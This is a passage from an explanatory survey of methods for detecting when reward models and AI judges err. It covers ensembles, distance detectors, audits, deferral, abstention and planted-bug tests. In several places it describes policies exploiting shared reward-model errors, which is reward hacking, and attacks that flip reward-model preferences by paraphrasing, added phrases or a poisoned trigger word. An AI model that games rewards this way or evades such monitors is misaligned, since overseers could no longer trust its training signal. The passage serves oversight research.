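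The choice of distance measure mattered a great deal. On one dataset, straight-line distance left normal and overoptimized responses heavily mixed. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two representations, was close to zero for both groups. The bottleneck mattered too, because outliers in a reward model without one did not reliably indicate a bad response.

Most of this evidence is in plots, so it is hard to compare with the energy score's detection rates. The faults GPT-4 checked for were also conspicuous ones that affect a whole response, whereas a proof with one false step might look almost identical to a sound one. The 1% cutoff is only approximate because the team discarded the most extreme familiar responses to make the rest fit the assumed bell-shaped distribution. This tends to make ordinary responses look more unusual than they are.

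The compression that helps the detector could also hide a change in what people want. If a hard-coded file path never affected people's choices between throwaway scripts, training favors discarding that information at the bottleneck. Two larger programs that differ only in this respect might then have the same representation, even though people now care about the difference, and no distance computed from that representation could reveal the problem.

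Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training, subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. They compared this with a KL penalty, using a policy based on Llama 2. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated the response trained with the distance penalty better in 57% of comparisons and the one trained with the KL penalty better in 13%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. The distance penalty also kept the share of flagged responses low, but this is weaker evidence of success because the policy was trained to reduce the same distance that the detector measures.

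### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models that make similar predictions on familiar comparisons may make different predictions on new ones. To use this as a warning, developers train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and measure the variance of their predictions. If three models each give response A a 50% chance of being preferred, they all predict that people would be split. If they instead give 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models have learned different rules. Statisticians call uncertainty about which rule is right epistemic, and more training data might resolve it.

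Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether this disagreement predicts errors in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They gave each copy of a pretrained language model a new, random final layer and trained it on a different random half of the comparisons. To measure error exactly, they first trained another model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking cases by disagreement also ranked them by error.

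The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so a model's confidence can match its overall error rate without indicating which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for human labeling. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection.

The ensemble members may have been too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

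On familiar comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been between equally good responses. More tellingly, the models' rankings diverged further as a policy trained against one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared their pretraining diverged less and gave higher scores to each other's top choices, so an ensemble of them would give a weaker warning of errors.

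Developers can also build disagreement between models into the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes using the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance as the reward. In the invented example below, all five models give a good response 1.5. A bad response deserves 1, but one model gives it 4 in the first case, and all five do in the second.

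| Rule | Good response | Bad response, one model wrong | Bad response, all five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Lowest | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 1.5 | 0.88 | 4 |

If one model is faulty, the average still favors the bad response and the other two rules favor the good one, but if five are faulty, all three rules favor the bad response. The lowest score and the variance are also meaningful only if the models use the same scale, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

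In one set of experiments, ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

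*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that maximizes the members' mean reward. This is the right policy if the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, but if they share a bias, the policy is optimized for the biased reward.

A simple model shows why disagreement can't reveal such a bias. Suppose each reward model's error is a shared bias b plus an independent error with variance s². The mean squared error of an average over K models is

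b² + s²/K

When b and s are both 1, this falls from 2 for a single model to 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. The disagreement among the models depends only on s, so it would be the same if b were 0 or 10.

In a layered scheme, the labels can give every model in the ensemble the same bias, because they reflect the assistant's blind spots. Varied pretraining would help little, since learning the labels well would itself make the models agree.

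### Bayesian reward models

An ensemble takes extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as the reason to look for an uncertainty estimate that needs less of both and that developers could add to any trained reward model.

Bayesian methods replace the single best set of parameters with a probability distribution over all the sets that fit the data. The calculation is simplest if only the final layer is uncertain. If a response has representation h and the score is r = w · h, the variance of the gap between two scores is

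Var(r_A − r_B) = (h_A − h_B)ᵀ Σ_w (h_A − h_B)

where Σ_w describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights w. The formula looks much like the Mahalanobis distance and has a similar weakness. If the reward model represents a flawed program and a sound one in the same way, h_A − h_B is zero, so the estimated uncertainty is zero as well.

Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian final layer on an image classifier. As they added training images of the familiar classes, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a single ordinary model. The extra images had reduced the estimated uncertainty about the classifier's weights but provided no information about the unfamiliar classes. Reward models may differ in the details, but more level-1 comparisons could likewise reduce the estimated uncertainty about level-2 work without improving the judgments.

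### When distance and disagreement conflict

Developers who use both distance and disagreement may get contradictory warnings. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with DPO, each with a stronger penalty than the last for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score from three small reward models as the reward.

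On these figures, disagreement among the three reward models was a better indicator of damage than distance from their training data. The policy trained with the strongest penalty gave responses closer to the center of that data than the policy with the weakest penalty did (an average cosine distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175), which would suggest it was safer. But the standard deviation of the three models' scores was higher under the strongest penalty, at 2.09 compared with 1.80. The paper's measure of damage, which compares growth in reward with growth in correct answers, was also higher, at 146 compared with 31.

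A response can be close to the center of the training data and still be unfamiliar. If half the training responses cluster around −1 and half around +1, their center is 0, where there may be no data. Sahoo and colleagues suggest instead that the cautious policies' responses were too similar and concentrated in a region where the reward models disagreed. In their conclusion, they still blame responses that moved away from the training data, but their own distance measurements contradict this.

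The damage figures are also unreliable. To measure growth, the team divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values plus a constant of about 0.0000001. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap between reward growth and accuracy growth reached about −3 million, which is roughly what the formula gives if the measured accuracy was zero at the start and 36% later. The damage total counts only positive gaps, so a zero at the start would make this run look nearly harmless whatever else happened.

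The experiment also had only three settings, and three values fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. The team measured distance before the further training and disagreement during it, so the two signals did not describe the same responses. The team used cosine distance, which had failed to separate good responses from bad ones in InfoRM. The experiment is a reason not to treat a short distance as proof of safety, but it doesn't establish that disagreement detects errors better.

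### Features inside the reward model

Some detectors check a reward model's internal states for particular patterns. A single number in those states often helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. It learns to reconstruct the original state from the few nonzero features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts.

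*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses these features to detect inputs that have fooled a reward model. The researchers started from comparisons that the model judged correctly and reversed its choice in one of three ways:

- GPT-4o paraphrased the words with the most influence on the scores until the choice flipped.
- The researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassuring phrase to the worse one.
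- They inserted a trigger word into the prompt of a model whose training data an attacker had poisoned, so that the word reversed its preferences.

For each comparison, they averaged the features over each response and took the difference between the two averages. They trained a small classifier on these differences to tell manipulated comparisons from ordinary ones, and tested it on held-out comparisons. The table gives its AUROC on Anthropic's harmlessness data, with and without the sparse autoencoder.

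| Reward model and manipulation | Original internal states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, paraphrase | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Skywork 8B, added phrases | 78.6% | 98.4% |
| Poisoned 7B model, trigger word | 61.1% | 98.2% |

On a second dataset, about truthful answers, the lowest AUROC with sparse features was 85.0%. The autoencoder computes these features from the same internal states, so they add no information, but they make the manipulation much easier for a small classifier to find.

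These figures are far higher than the energy score's 63% to 77%, but the test was easier. Each kind of manipulation had its own classifier, trained on examples of it, while the energy score had no examples of the shift it was supposed to detect. The researchers report that the advantage also holds for new variants of the manipulations, but a level-2 task could fool a reward model in a way that resembles none of them.

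In the main test, the reward model got every manipulated comparison wrong. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4o's paraphrasing instead of the errors. Paraphrases that left the choice unchanged would make a good control, since an error detector should not flag them.

Detecting a manipulation was also easier than undoing its effect. The researchers trained a correction that adjusts the scores based on which features are active. For the Skywork model on the harmlessness data, the correction restored the right choice in 81.3% of comparisons with added phrases but only 20.5% of those with paraphrases, even though the detector was almost perfect on both.

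Mechanistic anomaly detection is a more ambitious idea that would not need examples of each failure. Developers would study how a model produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then flag any new input whose output the model produces differently, even if the output looks normal. For example, if a reward model usually approves programs because they handle errors correctly, approving one because of a reassuring comment in the code would be an anomaly. The hard part is defining "differently", because every new input produces a slightly different pattern of activity, and most of these differences are harmless.

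### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Most of these detectors assume that the warning sign indicates an unfamiliar input and that the reward model is more likely to misjudge unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues dispute the first assumption, arguing that training a model only to tell familiar classes apart need not teach it what distinguishes those classes from everything else. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates the two.

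In one of their experiments, the researchers showed images of dogs to a classifier that had reached 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the classifier represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats.

Larger models reduce this problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best that any distance-based method could do. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, this detector's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of images. Real detectors did worse, because no one knows in advance which parts of the representation matter. For four smaller models, choosing the most useful parts raised the AUROC of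 the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best choice for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Confidence-based detectors had similar trouble with text. Li and colleagues used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the detectors also accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. But one of these datasets, SNLI, has the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and a detector meant to catch errors should not flag those.

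The figures from LeVine and colleagues show that the second assumption can be weak. At their accuracy rates, the reward model misjudges about 277 of the 1,000 familiar pairs in the earlier example and about 17 of the 50 with translated responses. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pairs would flag 33 that the model had judged correctly and miss 277 of the 294 errors. Some of those 277 probably reflect inconsistent human labels, but reward models still make many mistakes on familiar data that no test for unfamiliarity can find.

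Li and colleagues criticize confidence-based detectors for flagging familiar images that show several objects, where more than one label could be right. This objection matters less if developers want to find likely errors, whether or not the input is new. A reward model is more likely to choose wrongly when a comparison is close, so low confidence can be a good reason to send the comparison to another judge. Confidence-based detectors still miss confident mistakes, which are common under mild shifts.

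Weak detectors can also be useful for monitoring whole batches. At the rates for translated responses, the energy score would flag about 50 of 1,000 familiar pairs, and chance would usually change that number by no more than 14. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs had translated responses, it would flag about 97. A developer would then know that the batch had changed, but not which pairs. Miao and colleagues use their detector this way, tracking the share of flagged responses and stopping training if it jumps.

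Unfamiliarity is probably a better sign of error during policy training than in a fixed dataset. An unfamiliar response from a random source may be good or bad, but if a policy has started to produce it because it scores highly, there is more reason to suspect that the reward model overrates it. Unfamiliarity becomes a weaker sign of error if developers also penalize the policy for triggering the detector, since the policy can then get more reward by finding overrated responses that look familiar.

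Developers already know that a new level of a layered scheme will give the reward model unfamiliar work. If a reward model trained on summaries of short stories is then used to score summaries of novels, a sensitive detector might flag nearly all of them. The developers could use the first batch of these summaries as the new baseline, much as Miao and colleagues used responses from the starting policy. The detector would then reveal any later drift from that batch, but not whether the reward model had judged the batch correctly.

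## Detecting errors with trusted labels or a second judge

Developers need information from outside a reward model to find out whether it judges new work correctly. They can compare its verdicts with trusted labels, which are judgments known to be correct independently of the reward model, or with the verdicts of a second judge.

### The arithmetic of an audit

In an audit, developers draw a random sample of verdicts and compare them with trusted labels. If the accuracy on n verdicts is a, its standard error is

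√(a(1 − a) / n)

With 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors among n verdicts is (1 − e)^n. For 300 verdicts and an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%, so if an audit of that size finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

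A small audit can expose a large failure. In the earlier worked example, people approved 845 of the larger programs. The team believed about 12 of these were flawed, but 180 were. An expert who checked 20 of the approved programs at random would find about four flawed ones on average and have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

Rare failures are much harder to catch. Fluri and colleagues' chatbot could learn to answer every dangerous request in a style that made up 1 in 10,000 of its reward model's training examples. An audit of 300 training examples would have a 3% chance of including one in that style. After policy training, almost all of the chatbot's answers to dangerous requests would use the style, so an audit of those answers would easily find it.

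Developers need fresh audits at each level and again as the policy changes. Under the coverage bound described earlier, the error rate can be low at level 1 and much higher at level 2. Small changes are also easy to miss. If one audit of 100 verdicts finds 90% accuracy and the next audit of the same size finds 80%, the drop is only two standard errors of the difference.

An audit needs no more labels at higher levels, but each label takes longer to produce. Readers in Wu and colleagues' study needed more than 12 hours per novel, so 300 trusted judgments of book summaries would take over 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

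### Where trusted labels come from

When people can't judge the work directly, developers can plant flaws in it and see which ones the evaluator catches. McAleese and colleagues did this for OpenAI's code critics in 2024. The team asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained natural bugs, made by ChatGPT itself, that a rater had already noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. Neither set included natural bugs that raters had overlooked, the ones a level-2 assistant most needs to catch.

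Planted flaws also allow a rough estimate of how many natural flaws an assistant misses. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 planted flaws and finds 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to catch, the work contained 50 natural flaws and the assistant missed 10. If the assistant is only half as likely to catch a natural flaw as a planted one, the work contained 100 natural flaws and it missed 60.

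*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured this difference for 12 language models that reviewed hardware designs. Each of 42 designs had one version with a bug that a language model had made by accident and another with a bug planted by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Planted bugs also don't measure false alarms, the more common mistake. On the full set of 114 designs, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

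There are more natural ways to plant flaws. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) ask coding agents to add a feature to a program, and they keep the cases where the agent accidentally breaks existing tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. But a bug that looks natural to an expert may still be easier for a model to catch, so Mahmud's comparison of miss rates is a more direct test.

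A model can also pass a test of this kind by using a shortcut. *RXSynth* (2026) uses pairs of Java methods, one buggy and one repaired. Repairs usually add code, so a rule based only on length was right 84.7% of the time. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not make the method longer, two small trained models fell to about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%.

Developers can also include tasks whose answers they have but withhold from the evaluator, such as competition problems with official solutions. These tasks tend to have clear answers, and they may have appeared in the evaluator's pretraining data. An evaluator that does well on them could still be poor at judging whether a research plan is worthwhile.

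Trusted labels can also come from experts who recheck a sample of the ordinary raters' work. Repeating the original rating may reveal few errors. McAleese and colleagues found that when a second contractor rated answers that a first had called "flawless", only 6% got a much lower rating. When contractors saw a critique that identified a problem, they gave a much lower rating in 24% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had found a problem.

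Even expert labels can be wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, re-examined 42 mathematical solutions that experts had marked as correct at every step and found that five were invalid. No audit could establish an error rate of 1% with labels this unreliable. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy designs were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to have missed.

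Finally, some labels arrive later, when a program crashes or an experiment fails. They mostly concern work the evaluator approved, because nobody runs the programs it rejected, so they reveal missed flaws but few false alarms. The policy may also have changed by the time they arrive.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Developers can use a better but slower judge only when the reward model is uncertain, a practice researchers call deferral. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. Its reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A final layer estimates how far a new pair lies from the training data. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and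 uses its verdict instead of the reward model's.

The table shows the results on two benchmarks. RM-Bench is the harder one, because its responses often have a misleading style.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if chosen at random | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | | 1,113 s |
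| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | | 5,642 s |

On RM-Bench, deferral gained 13.9 of a possible 20.1 points in about half the time. The other 6.2 points were lost on the 56% of pairs left to the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 would have been about 11 points more accurate on those pairs, so the reward model made many mistakes that its uncertainty estimate did not flag.

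The benefit for policy training is less clear. With 18.3% of comparisons deferred to the judge, the trained policy's win rate on difficult prompts was 29.8%, versus 28.1% without deferral. But when the team sent a random 6.4% of comparisons to the judge, the win rate fell to 26.5%. Sending comparisons to a better judge should not make the policy worse, so differences of this size may be noise.

The system works because DeepSeek-R1 is usually right about the cases it receives. If no available model is reliable at a given level, the uncertain cases would have to go to people who can judge them correctly.

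### Abstaining to keep the error rate low

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, designed a system that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen target, with 95% confidence. Its judges decide whether a model has answered a factual question correctly:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
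2. If not, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. The system accepts this verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person.

To set the thresholds, the team runs the judge on cases with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, it counts the errors among the verdicts that the system would accept and calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. The rule about 300 labels with no errors is a special case of this bound. For a target of 10%, at most 4 of 100 accepted verdicts may be wrong, or about 84 of 1,000. Among the pairs that meet the target, the team picks the one that accepts the most verdicts. The guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance, so the team also reports a more cautious version that corrects for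 searching over many pairs.

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But with a low target, the system often abstained on nearly every case. The table shows the share of cases the system decided when Qwen3-14B was the judge. HotpotQA is the harder dataset, with questions that require combining several facts.

| Answers from | Dataset | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
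|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TriviaQA | 12% | 46% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 0% | 7% | 53% |

The same judge decided fewer cases when a stronger model had written the answers. In a layered scheme, a judge would probably abstain more often as the policy improved, and the cases it left to people would be harder for them to settle.

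The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Badshah and colleagues note that any change of task, answering model or judge breaks this assumption and requires recalibration. Adding a level to a layered scheme usually changes all three, and every policy update changes the answering model.

The worked example shows how an error bound can fail without recalibration. People approved 695 familiar programs, of which 30 were flawed. From these figures, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts the share of flawed programs among approved ones below 6%. Among approved larger programs, the share was 21.3%, and the original calculation could not have revealed the increase.

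Badshah and colleagues tested the system under one kind of drift by repeating the web searches about three months later. The error rates stayed below their targets even though many of the top results had changed. This was a mild test, because the questions, answers and judge were the same.

### Choosing which cases experts should label

If experts can label only a few cases, developers want to choose the ones whose labels would be most informative. Labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the judge's lack of knowledge, but not uncertainty from disagreement among the experts.

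Lail (2026) separates these two causes in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would split on a case, and a statistical model treats the prediction as worth a certain number of expert labels, a number Lail calls trust. Suppose the judge predicts that 70% of experts would approve a program, with a trust of 5. This counts as 3.5 approvals and 1.5 rejections. If one real expert then approves the program and four reject it, the totals become 4.5 and 5.5, so the estimate falls to 45%.

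The uncertainty about the next expert's vote is the sum of two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

An estimate of 50% has the same total uncertainty whether it is based on 1,000 votes or two. With 1,000 votes, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from disagreement among voters, so another label would add almost no information. Another label would add much more if there were only two votes.

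Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice, using descriptions that ranged from uninformative to detailed. GPT-5.6 Terra read each description and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and 0.08 with the randomness of the dice. The judge's stated confidence was a much worse guide to its error. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description revealed only that the die was weighted, although the errors were about equally large.

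The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 human labels each. Having experts label the tenth of the pairs that ranked highest for the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when the pairs were ranked by total uncertainty. Simply choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did almost as well, removing 14.3. The method had assigned nearly the same trust to every pair, so the number of existing labels largely determined its ignorance ranking.

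This limits what the method can do at the start of a new level, when no case has labels. If the trust is also the same for every case, ranking by ignorance is nearly the same as ranking by total uncertainty. The method would need information about which cases are less familiar to the judge, and Lail found no public dataset suitable for testing that.

Labels chosen in this way can't replace an audit. If experts label the 100 cases where the judge seems most uncertain and find 30 errors, the overall error rate is probably well below 30%. Developers still need a random sample to measure that rate and to check the judge's confident verdicts.

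### Searching for errors that experts can confirm

Another way to save experts' time is to have models look for specific errors. Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVerify for mathematical proofs:

1. A proposer splits a proof into parts, usually up to two times, and looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part.
2. A validator examines each proposed error 16 times and decides whether it is substantial, minor or imaginary.
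3. If enough of these votes call any one error substantial, the system rejects the proof. Experts review the proofs that pass.

The design assumes that checking a specific alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that the system rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Nie and colleagues chose because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably.

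| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs that experts had to review by 46%, or 57% with the trained validator. The reduction is largest when valid proofs are rare. If 5% of the candidates are valid, an expert using whole-proof voting would read about 13 Putnam proofs for each valid one. The number falls to about 7 with OSVerify and about 3 with the trained validator.

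These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose each rejection threshold using the test proofs. In a fairer check, the team set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

OSVerify handles missed errors better than DeepSeek's automatic labeling, which gave a proof full marks if checking confirmed no reported flaws. OSVerify sends such a proof to an expert, so a missed error takes up the expert's time but does not become a wrong training label. The greater danger is that the system rejects a valid proof of an unfamiliar kind and nobody looks at it again. An occasional audit of rejected proofs would reveal these mistakes.

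With stronger models, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results held after corrections. A confirmed mistake is a trusted label that a proof is flawed, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a proof is sound, because nobody knows how many mistakes it missed.

### How much a second judge adds

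Suppose two judges each miss a share m of all flaws, and the correlation between their misses is φ. The share that both miss is

m² + φ · m(1 − m)

| Correlation | Each judge misses 10% | Each judge misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 36% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 58% |

The assistant in the worked example missed 180 of the 300 flaws in larger programs, or 60%. A second judge with the same miss rate but independent errors would reduce this to 108. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.9, both would miss 173.

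The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. It is the average correlation between the errors of two models, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of φ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, which is about 2.2 for these nine. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

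Judges may be especially likely to share confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the other judges repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Deferring from Jev to one of these judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. Some of the shared errors may not be real, because the judges were usually stricter than the human raters, who may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

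DeepSeek-R1 helped much more in Xu and colleagues' system because it was 20 points more accurate than the reward model on RM-Bench. Asking the same model again adds very little. When Mahmud asked three models to judge each design five times, each model gave the same verdict all five times on at least 93% of the designs, and majority voting did not improve any model's accuracy.

Developers can't measure the correlation between errors from the verdicts alone, because they need to know which verdicts are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking each combination of model and judge against known answers, since a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct. A correlation measured at one level may underestimate the correlation at the next, particularly if both judges learned from labels made with the same assistant.

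A second judge can still make an audit more efficient. When two judges give yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong in every disagreement. If they disagree on a share d of cases and are both wrong on a share s, their average error rate is

d/2 + s

Developers can measure d without any labels, but they need trusted labels to measure s. They could therefore ask experts to settle the disagreements and spend the rest of the budget on checking a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. If the experts find no errors in 300 of these cases, the judges are probably both wrong in less than about 1% of the cases where they agree. This estimate applies only to that level and that version of the policy.
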